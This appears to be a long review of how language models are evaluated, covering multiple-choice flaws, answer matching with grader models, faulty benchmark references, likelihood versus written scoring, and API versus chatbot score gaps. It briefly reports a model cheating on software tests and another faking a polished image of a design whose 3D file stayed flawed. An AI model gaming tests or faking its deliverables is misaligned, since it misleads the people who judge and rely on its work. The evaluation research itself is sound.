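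Some tasks are easier to turn into multiple choice than others. A calculation usually has one correct result, so a tester can invent a few wrong ones to go with it. Doing the same for a floor plan is much harder. Even when the conversion is possible, it changes what the model has to do.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses sets to describe how writing a reply differs from multiple choice. Let A be the set of all correct answers to a question. A model that writes a reply succeeds if the reply belongs to A. In multiple choice, the model gets one member of A along with several wrong answers, and only has to pick out the correct one. It can sometimes do that without being able to produce any member of A.

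One example is a question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine of the options have a unit, such as "2.3 J/K" and "−4.8 J/K". The correct option, "0", has none, so someone who knows no physics could pick it as the odd one out. The total change is zero because the gas gains about 2.9 J/K and its surroundings lose the same amount.

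To find out how common such clues are, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another part.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from guessing (%) | Accuracy from the options alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |
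| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

Attempts to fix the problem can make it worse. Other researchers selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, to reduce such flaws, yet the trained model did better on it than on the full HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro includes extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, which should have made guessing harder, but the machine-written options seem easier to recognize.

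These figures show how much the options reveal about the answer, not how much models benefit from this in an ordinary test. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Google's Gemma 3 27B also missed the clue in the nitrogen question. It calculated 2.88 J/K for the gas, didn't find that number in the list, and chose the nearest option, 3.2 J/K.

### Matching a reply against a reference answer

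Chandak and colleagues recommend a method they call answer matching, in which the model sees only the question and writes a reply. A grader model then gets the question, the reply and the reference answer, and decides whether the reply matches the reference. The grader doesn't have to be able to solve the problem itself. Under their instructions, it accepts paraphrases, more specific answers ("Labrador" for "dog") and numbers within 1% of the reference.

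They compared this with other methods on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. MATH suits the purpose because a program can check the final answers by fixed rules, and because a multiple-choice version already exists. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, and the researchers measured how often each method's verdicts agreed with the program's, question by question. Their measure was Scott's π:

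π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of questions on which the two verdicts agree, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each method marks an answer correct. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both methods marked half the answers correct, a π of 0.26 would mean they agreed on 63% of questions, and a π of 0.97 would mean they agreed on 98.5%.

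| Method | Agreement with the true verdict (π) |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of each option, cloze format | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| True-or-false verdict on each option separately | 0.43 |
| Grader model without a reference answer (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.72 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice gave the wrong result, the model received credit for a question it had failed to answer on its own. The true-or-false method estimated the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often differed on which questions the model could answer. Reference answers greatly improved grading. Qwen3-1.7B with a reference answer did far better than DeepSeek-V3 without one, although DeepSeek-V3 is hundreds of times larger.

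The result for likelihood scoring is striking, but it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on problems that are hard to solve without writing out the steps. The gap could be much smaller on questions that only require recalling a fact.

Chandak and colleagues had to grade answers in ordinary language by hand. Two of them independently marked about 800 replies on MMLU-Pro and another 800 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The replies came from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. The larger models that compared replies with a reference answer agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple choice and graders without a reference answer did clearly worse.

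This is good evidence that models can match replies to a reference answer, but the human graders used the same reference, so a mistake in it would have misled both. Chandak and colleagues also kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer. That left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, and removed many in law, psychology and history. The results therefore apply to questions with one right answer that can be worded in many ways. They say matching doesn't suit translation, summaries, proofs or code.

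Changing the method also changed the rankings of the 17 models compared. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably when they had to write their answers. Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell on GPQA-Diamond. Closed models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, perhaps because their developers had tuned them for chat. Using a different matching model did not change the rankings significantly.

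Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even though it used an extra model. The tested models wrote longer replies when they were given options, because they often solved the problem first and then started again if their answer wasn't listed.

### What each scoring method can check

Answer matching is one of several ways to score free text, and the right choice depends on the task. For example, if the task is to draw any graph that contains a cycle, most correct answers won't resemble the reference, but a short program can check each one directly.

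| Method | What it can check | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match or fixed rules | Whether a short answer has the expected form | Correct answers in another form |
| Running code against tests | Whether a program works on the tested inputs | Untested inputs, and programs written to fool the tests |
| Computer proof checker | Whether every step of a proof follows | Formal statements that don't express the intended problem |
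| Grader model with a reference answer | Whether a reply means the same as the reference | Other correct answers, and mistakes in the reference |
| Grader model without a reference answer | Any reply at all | Mistakes the grader would make itself |
| Human judgment | Quality and usefulness | Large numbers of replies, and cases where experts disagree |

Fixed rules can fail to recognize correct formulas. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong, and reported the results in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* In one PHYBench problem, the reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote P/(3√6), which is equal, but the benchmark's scoring program gave it zero. Finding the answer inside a longer reply causes further errors, which a later section covers.

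One way to grade such tasks is to ask for numbers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Many originally had formulas as answers. The researchers added values for the quantities in these problems and asked for the numerical result, because a grader model could make errors when comparing formulas. For example, they added a coupling strength, a refractive index and a speed to a question about how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light, so that the answer became a pair of numbers.

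Matching a number that is hard to guess is strong evidence that the model got the right result, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was sound. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, makes this point about numerical agreement and code that runs successfully. A tester who cares about the reasoning has to read it or have a computer check it.

Any program that behaves correctly can pass a code test, however it is written, but so can a program that exploits the test. *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. The number of passed tests can therefore overstate a model's ability unless someone also checks how the model passed them.

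Proof checkers are much harder to fool. A program such as Lean verifies every step, so it accepts any valid proof and needs no reference proof. The obstacle has been translating ordinary mathematics into formal language, but models now do this too. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. People still need to check that the formal statement matches what they meant.

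### How grader models go wrong

Grader models without a reference answer tend to err by accepting wrong answers. Chandak and colleagues found that this accounted for more than 80% of the mistakes DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made when grading this way.

Giving the grader a reference answer helps a great deal, as the results on MATH show. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, also uses a grader model with reference answers. In an audit by Ansari and colleagues, reviewers looked at 98 of its physics questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had received no credit. They found that the grader had rejected a correct answer to a sound question in only four cases. However, they didn't review the answers that the grader had accepted, so the audit can't show whether the grader was too generous.

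AI judges do much worse on complex work. The Center for AI Safety tested whether they could replace human judges on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. The Decoder reported that the AI judges' scores were almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8. They still ranked the models correctly.

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same test, gives human-judged scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. The AI judges must therefore have given both models around 20%. According to the report, the researchers had calibrated the judges on older models. Newer models may fail in less obvious ways, so an unchanged judge that was accurate last year can become too lenient.

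In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of its design, while the actual 3D model remained flawed. A judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which took some of the same skills as doing the work.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a perfect grader gives the wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with web search and software tools, answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution.

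Experts wrote these problems about their own specialties, so carelessness alone does not explain the faulty reference answers. These errors matter more as models improve. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, the errors hardly affect the score of a model that gets 30% right, but they may account for most of the apparent mistakes of a model that gets nearly everything right.

Ansari and colleagues found the problem on a larger scale. The table shows what their reviewers concluded about questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had received no credit.

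| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | Faulty question or reference | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 apparent failures were model errors. Some of the faulty reference answers were impossible. One question about the angles between stars asked for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), which can never be negative, but the reference answer was −√2. The model had correctly answered 2 − √2.

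The exact numbers are less certain than the general finding. Two reviewers looked at 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third reviewer settled. The reviewers also saw an AI-written assessment, which may have influenced them.

The corrected scores also need care. Removing the 86 faulty questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam from 47.3% to 78.7%. But removing questions that a model failed, for any reason, will raise its score. The original score amounts to about 96 correct answers out of 202, and 96 out of the remaining 116 would already be about 83%. The increase is therefore only as trustworthy as the reviewers' decisions. Faulty questions on which the model happened to match a wrong reference answer stayed in the test.

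CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics, gives better evidence. Experts reviewed every question, including those the model had answered correctly, and repaired 29 instead of removing them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Wrong reference answers also affect likelihood scoring and multiple choice. If the options for the star question had included −√2 but not 2 − √2, even a model capable of solving it could not have given the correct answer. A written reply at least lets a reviewer follow the working and see where it differs from the reference.

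### Work that only people can judge

The 240 freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) have no single correct answer. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and the work includes architecture, video, product design, game development and data analysis. Each project has a written brief, any files the work requires, and the finished product that a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9.

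An AI agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. The result is usually a set of files rather than a chat reply, but people evaluate it as they do text, by judging the output without needing the model's probabilities. Likelihood scoring seems to make little sense here, because the probability a model gives to the contents of one architect's 3D file is almost no evidence of whether it could design a building.

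Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They now ask human evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time. But evaluators can often agree by chance, which is why Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π instead of simple agreement. If evaluators pass only 2.5% of projects, two people who pass projects at random at that rate will agree about 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 16%, they would agree only about 73% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would be much stronger evidence that the evaluators are reliable.

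The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. Some of this progress comes from changes in how the models were tested. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. The Center also allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, and the other models up to $50.

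Scores on open-ended tasks depend heavily on the standard used. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored the results against a list of criteria, and the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work can earn enough partial credit for a high score and still be unacceptable to an employer.

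### Recasting open tasks as multiple choice

Human judges are expensive, and generating text takes a lot of computation. A long answer can require thousands of runs of the model, while likelihood scoring needs only a few. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) therefore proposed converting open tasks into ones that take fewer resources to evaluate, and tested whether scores on the converted tasks track scores on the originals.

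The study used eight open base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: three Pythia models, two OLMo models, OLMo 2, Amber and Crystal. For each model, it tested several checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The tasks were school math problems (GSM8K), trivia (TriviaQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) and programming in six languages (HumanEvalPack).

Each task was recast in two ways. The first version was multiple choice, with wrong answers added to the correct one. The option with the highest likelihood, adjusted for length, counted as the model's answer. Some wrong answers were correct answers to other questions, and others were plausible alternatives written by Llama 3.1 70B. For programming, the wrong option was a slightly broken version of the correct program. The second version had no wrong answers and measured only the log-probability of the correct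 one.

In the table, "during training" is the correlation between the proxy and original scores across a model's checkpoints, averaged over the models. "Ranking" measures how well the two scores agree on the order of the models. For both, 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Multiple choice: during training | Multiple choice: ranking | Correct answer only: during training | Correct answer only: ranking | Speed-up from multiple choice |
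|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 2.1× |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.90 | 13.4× |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 5.5× |
| HumanEvalPack | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.19 | −0.43 | 130.6× |

Multiple-choice scores followed the original scores fairly well on all four tasks. Evaluation time fell more than 35-fold on average, mostly because programming went from nearly two hours to under a minute. Measuring only the probability of the correct answer was unreliable. On TriviaQA, that probability fell as training went on, even though the models' written answers improved, and Hangya and colleagues have no explanation for this.

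These results challenge the premise, since they show that a task requiring written answers can have a useful substitute that doesn't require them. But the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Most scores rise during training, so two tests can correlate well without measuring quite the same ability. On GSM8K, the multiple-choice score rose early and then leveled off, while the ability to write correct solutions jumped later, so anyone tracking only the multiple-choice score would have missed the jump. The rankings also include few models. The published p-values match a comparison of five models, not eight, and with five models, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90.

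Chandak and colleagues found almost no agreement between likelihood scoring and the true verdicts on MATH. This appears to conflict with the findings of Hangya and colleagues, but they compared average scores, whereas Chandak and colleagues compared verdicts on individual questions. A test that takes little compute can show that a model is improving at math and still be nearly useless for finding out which problems the model can solve.

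The approach is less convincing for the models most people use. Hangya and colleagues tested only small base models, and they caution that larger ones may behave differently. A reasoning model gets many of its answers by working through a problem, but a recast test has it rate steps that someone else wrote. When they removed the written steps from the GSM8K answers and measured only the probability of the final number, the correlation during training fell from 0.81 to 0.13.

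Choosing between a correct program and a slightly broken copy doesn't test whether a model can plan a program, run it and fix its mistakes. For a project in the Remote Labor Index, it isn't clear what the wrong options would be. Testers also usually can't get the probabilities that a closed model assigns to answers they supply. They could show the options in the prompt and have the model write its choice, but the model could then use clues in the options to choose.

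Hangya and colleagues recommend following a model during training with multiple-choice tests, which take less compute, while still running generative tests occasionally to keep the estimates accurate. Using both kinds of score from the three previous checkpoints, they predicted the next checkpoint's generative score from its multiple-choice score with an average error of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the task.

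## How closely test scores match what chatbot users see

The third argument for generative-only evaluation is that chatbot users read a model's replies and never see its probabilities, so a score based on text should predict their experience better than one based on probabilities.

Biderman and colleagues write that generative evaluation "might serve as a better proxy" for performance in real applications, because most applications need a model to write. They still see a use for likelihood scoring with base models and weaker models, but this only slightly weakens the case for generative evaluation, since few people chat with base models.

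OpenAI makes a more confident claim for *simple-evals*, its small library of benchmark programs. The prompts use plain instructions such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", with no solved examples, and the model reasons in writing before it answers. OpenAI calls this "a better reflection of the models' performance in realistic usage" and describes older practices, such as showing solved examples, as carryovers from testing base models.

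The argument for evaluating models by their generated text depends on this method giving different results from likelihood scoring often enough to matter. It also depends on testers collecting much the same text that users get, which few studies have checked.

### Where probabilities and written answers disagree

Letter scoring made sense for the models that came before chatbots. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that testers gave older models such as BERT an extra output layer that could only choose among the listed options. Base models such as GPT-3 wrote replies that were hard to interpret. Instruction-tuned models write clearer replies, but these may not begin with a letter.

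*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) tested ten models from the LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral families and compared the answers they gave in freely written replies with those selected by two scoring methods, one based on the probability of each answer letter and the other on the likelihood of each whole option. On MMLU, letter scoring selected the same option as the written reply on 84.5% of questions for Llama 2 70B Chat, but on only 39.2% for Mistral 7B Instruct. For the first LLaMA 7B, a base model, the figure was 25.2%, about the rate expected by chance with four options. For seven of the ten models, whole-option scoring matched the written reply even less often than letter scoring did.

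Average accuracy can hide such disagreement. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored 31.8% when judged by the probabilities of the answer letters and 32.6% when judged by its written answers, yet the two methods chose the same option on only 69.3% of questions. One MMLU question asks whether a driver who brakes to avoid a ball, or a parent who teaches children the xylophone, has done something clearly wrong. Both likelihood methods selected the option that blames only the parent, while the model's written reply blamed only the driver. Neither did anything wrong, so both answers are marked incorrect, but a user would have seen a different mistake from the one the likelihood methods recorded.

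In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) examined why a model's written reply can differ from the answer its letter probabilities favor. They gave six instruction-tuned models questions from MMLU and 414 survey questions on public issues, then used trained classifiers to identify the option each reply had chosen. On the survey questions, the reply and the letter probabilities disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% of the time for Llama 2 70B. Some replies opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure", so the first token was a poor guide to the answer. Others were refusals, which made up to 51.4% of Llama 2 7B's replies. The survey included "Refused" as an option, but a model that declines in its own words doesn't start with that option's letter.

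The table shows their results on MMLU, along with those of Wang, Hu and colleagues for Gemma 7B. All the models are instruction-tuned and were prompted to give only a single letter.

| Model | Text and letter scoring disagree (%) | Accuracy from text (%) | Accuracy from letter scoring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 50.8 | 30.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
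| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The first three models lost between 6 and 21 points under letter scoring, and the other four lost less than 2. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models began with a space. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried reading a later token instead. This made letter scoring slightly more consistent when they reworded questions or reordered options, but it was still less consistent than the text answers.

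Mistral 7B Instruct did far better here than in Lyu and colleagues' tests, probably partly because their prompt let the model reply freely.

Stricter instructions also reduced disagreement on the survey questions for five of the six models, as the wording changed from asking the model to select an option to ordering it to start with a single letter. Showing a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" did not work as well. With that sample in the prompt, letter scoring selected C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. The model's written answers remained more evenly spread. A researcher who looked only at the probabilities could have mistaken the effect of the sample for the model's opinion.

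Letter scoring can also give credit for answers that no user would receive. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it scored zero on its written answers, but letter scoring still recorded a choice for each question.

### Tests of misgendering and social bias

Multiple-choice exams can be scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters. Tests of how a model treats people often compare the probabilities of whole sentences instead. In both cases, the results can differ from what the model writes.

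Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, adapted three tests of misgendering so that each had a likelihood version and a generative version. In one example, a passage gives Reise's pronouns as xe/xem/xyrs and later leaves a gap for a pronoun. For the likelihood version, the researchers filled the gap with forms of "he", "she", "they" and "xe" and checked which made the passage most probable. For the generative version, the model continued the passage, and a program checked the first pronoun it wrote. Across six open-weight models, the two versions disagreed in 20.2% of cases, and in 24.2% when the correct pronoun was "xe".

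On the MISGENDERED test, the verdicts from the two versions had almost no correlation, partly because most verdicts were "correct", which left little variation to correlate. But on TANGO, where the researchers made the gapped sentences from the models' own continuations, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Subramonian and colleagues conclude that the models would be unlikely to write sentences like those in MISGENDERED, so the probabilities of those sentences are a poor guide to the models' behavior.

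Two of the researchers also read 2,400 continuations and found problems that neither automatic version could detect. Models often repeated the person's name or occupation instead of using a pronoun, especially Llama 70B when the pronoun was "xe". Some continuations stated that Elizabeth, whose stated pronouns were he/him, was a girl. The program also missed wrong pronouns later in the text and sometimes counted a pronoun that referred to someone else. The generated text therefore contained more of what a reader would notice, but the automatic score captured only part of it.

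Subramonian and colleagues recommend choosing the evaluation that matches how people will use the model. This favors generated text for a chatbot, and likelihood scoring for a system that ranks sentences from another source, such as candidate transcripts in speech recognition.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, a study of social bias, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B that it was, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee, then had it answer MMLU questions. Scores varied less across these personas with likelihood scoring (an average standard deviation of 0.013) than with written answers (0.020). If the personas don't really change what the model knows, the extra variation in the written answers is noise, which is some evidence in favor of likelihood scoring.

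But a steadier score on exam questions did not help find bias. Sorokovikova and colleagues also tested larger models by their written answers, and only two of 720 comparisons between personas remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They then had four models advise users on what salary to request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and mostly suggested lower ones to refugees than to expatriates. Both tests used written answers, so the bias appeared because of the change in task rather than the scoring method.

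### Whether newer models have closed the gap

In the 2024 studies, the larger Llama 2 models showed less disagreement than the smaller ones, so one might expect later models to show hardly any. This seems to be right for simple questions. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three Qwen3 models (4 to 14 billion parameters) reading questions that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Whenever a program could identify an answer in the model's written response, that answer matched the letter with the highest likelihood.

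The gap returned when the prompt was more complicated. Guo and colleagues showed the models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on the same passage, then asked how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question still ended with its own instruction to choose a letter, and the models usually followed that instruction first. In one set of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was a letter for 118 of them, and the five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

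The scoring program ignored the letters, rescaled the tiny probabilities of the five numbers to add up to one, and produced a normal-looking forecast. To check such forecasts, Guo and colleagues measured how often a note that led to a correct answer received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and the three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49. Reading the replies could have revealed the problem. In one, the model wrote "A" and then, on the next line, its actual forecast of 50.

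Testers can fix this and still use probabilities. When Guo and colleagues started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the average rose to 0.62. But testers have to notice the fault first, and it also occurs in published software. The lm-polygraph library estimates a model's confidence by asking whether its answer is true and reading the probability of the word "True". On MMLU, with reasoning turned off, two of the three Qwen3 models were about to write an answer letter rather than "True" or "False" on nearly every question, and the third on most. The resulting confidence scores were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

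The first token of a modern chatbot's reply may reveal little. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave a single opening token a probability of 0.995. When the researchers forced it to begin with less probable tokens, it solved school math problems about equally often, so the probability of an opening token mostly reflected style in this model. With the base version of the same model, less probable openings led to more wrong answers.

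Models that reason before they answer make the first token even harder to use. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which classifies replies by their first token, had to insert an empty reasoning section to read that token from DeepSeek-R1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus. A letter score read this way would leave out the model's reasoning. The gap between test scores and what users see is narrower for newer models when they give short, direct answers, but many of them no longer answer that way by default.

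### The same prompts in the API and the chatbot

All these studies treat the text a tester collects as the text a user would see. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, the Stanford researchers sent identical prompts to the APIs and websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, covering seven systems.

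The researchers used 858 questions from six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and added samples from tests of social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy (a tendency to side with the user). They ran every prompt five times through each chatbot's website and five times through its API. For each website query, they opened a new chat in a fresh browser, turned off memory and chat history, and submitted the matching API request within seconds. They disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude, and told Gemini not to search the web because they couldn't turn its search off. They scored both sets of replies with the same program.

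All seven systems scored higher through the API than on their websites, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. For comparison, the API scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points across the benchmarks. The websites were also less consistent. Repeated runs gave the same result on an item, right or wrong, 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the API.

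Some individual gaps were much larger. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website than through the API. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on the sycophancy test, which checks whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute even after the roles are reversed. Someone relying on the API result would have substantially underestimated how often the chatbot does this.

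The route also changed which system came out ahead. BBQ in this table is the test of social bias, and the scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | System | API | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| BBQ | GPT-5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| WinoGrande | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
| WinoGrande | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 |

The correlation between the API ranking and the website ranking averaged 0.52 (1 would mean the same order) over the nine benchmarks. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on the test of factual knowledge, where scores ran from 12% to 63%. Large differences between systems mostly carried over to the websites. Systems with similar scores can change places by chance even between two runs through the same API, so using the website instead of the API probably doesn't explain all the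 reordering.

The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the website. Chatbots add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Versions of these prompts were public for five of the systems. Adding them to the API requests made the replies about as inconsistent as those on the websites but barely changed accuracy. The average gap between API and website scores, counting differences in either direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered for only one combination of model and test, GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag. The public copies of the system prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could explain more of the gap.

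More fundamentally, the API and the website may not run the same model. Providers generally don't reveal which version their websites use, so Wang, Baumann and colleagues had to choose the closest match. They treated Gemini's "Fast" and "Thinking" options, for example, as low and high reasoning settings of one API model. If a website uses a different version, part of the gap between API and chatbot scores comes from the difference in models, not from the chatbot's extra software. This matters for explaining the gap, but much less for deciding whether an API score can stand in for a chatbot score, because users get whichever model the website runs.

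The audit also turned off memory and web search, which many people leave on. Search would probably improve answers to factual questions, so the gap these users experience could be smaller or larger than 3.4 points. The audit used one subscription level per provider, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

The audit didn't include likelihood scores, which Claude doesn't return, so it can't show directly whether text or probabilities match the website's results more closely. For the four models in the earlier table that usually answered with a letter, switching from letter scoring to text changed accuracy by less than 2 points, which is less than the average difference between API and website. This comparison is rough because the models and questions were different, but for models that follow instructions well, the choice between API and website may affect accuracy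 as much as the choice between text and letter scoring.

### Exam questions and real requests

Even a test of the chatbot itself is open to the objection that people rarely send it exam questions. Lyu and colleagues point out that users don't usually list possible answers or supply solved examples, and that they expect an explanation. Users may want a story, or holiday suggestions that meet certain constraints. Few would type even the instruction quoted from *simple-evals*, which tells the model to solve a multiple choice problem.

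Lyu and colleagues correlated five models' scores in each MMLU subject with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people see replies from two models and vote for the better one. The match was better in subjects such as politics and business, and weak in college mathematics, college physics and formal logic. They scored the models on written answers as well as on likelihoods, so scoring text does not seem to remove the mismatch. However, five models are too few for reliable correlations, and voters have biases. Lyu and colleagues cite research showing that people often prefer longer, more fluent replies even when these contain factual errors.

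A defender of generative-only evaluation can answer that this objection concerns the questions, and that scoring text allows better ones, such as the salary test. Benchmarks have been moving in this direction. Lambert describes a shift from tests of basic knowledge and chat style in 2022 and 2023 to tests of whole pieces of work carried out inside products.

A written reply is closer to what a chatbot user sees than the probability a model assigns to an answer letter, and better questions bring a test closer to real use. But an API score is still an estimate of how the chatbot on the website will perform, so a business choosing between two chatbots with similar API scores would do well to try its own requests on both websites. This is difficult on a large scale. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and they warn that providers' terms of service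 may restrict automated use of the websites.

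## Errors in reading the answer out of the text

A chatbot user can understand an answer in almost any wording, but a benchmark program has to find the answer in the reply before marking it, and it may find the wrong one or none at all. When comparing models by their text, the main danger is that the same program may extract answers much more accurately from some models' replies than from others'.

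### How a text pattern finds an answer

Many programs search replies with a regular expression, a short formula that describes the text to look for. One such pattern is

answer is ([A-J])

The pattern matches the words "answer is", a space, and one capital letter from A to J, which is enough for tests with up to ten options. The round brackets mark the part to keep, so the program gets back only the letter. If the pattern matches in several places, a typical program takes the first match.

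Suppose the question is "Which noble gas makes up about 1% of the air?" and the options are A (helium), B (neon), C (argon, the correct answer) and D (krypton). The table shows four invented replies.

| Reply | Letter found | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| "Argon makes up about 0.9% of the air, so the answer is C." | C | The program marks the reply correctly |
| "It has to be argon, so I choose C." | None | The program misses a correct answer |
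| "A common wrong answer is B, but argon is far more abundant than neon, so C." | B | The program takes an option mentioned in passing |
| "Nitrogen and oxygen make up about 99% of the air, which leaves" | None | The reply stops before the answer |

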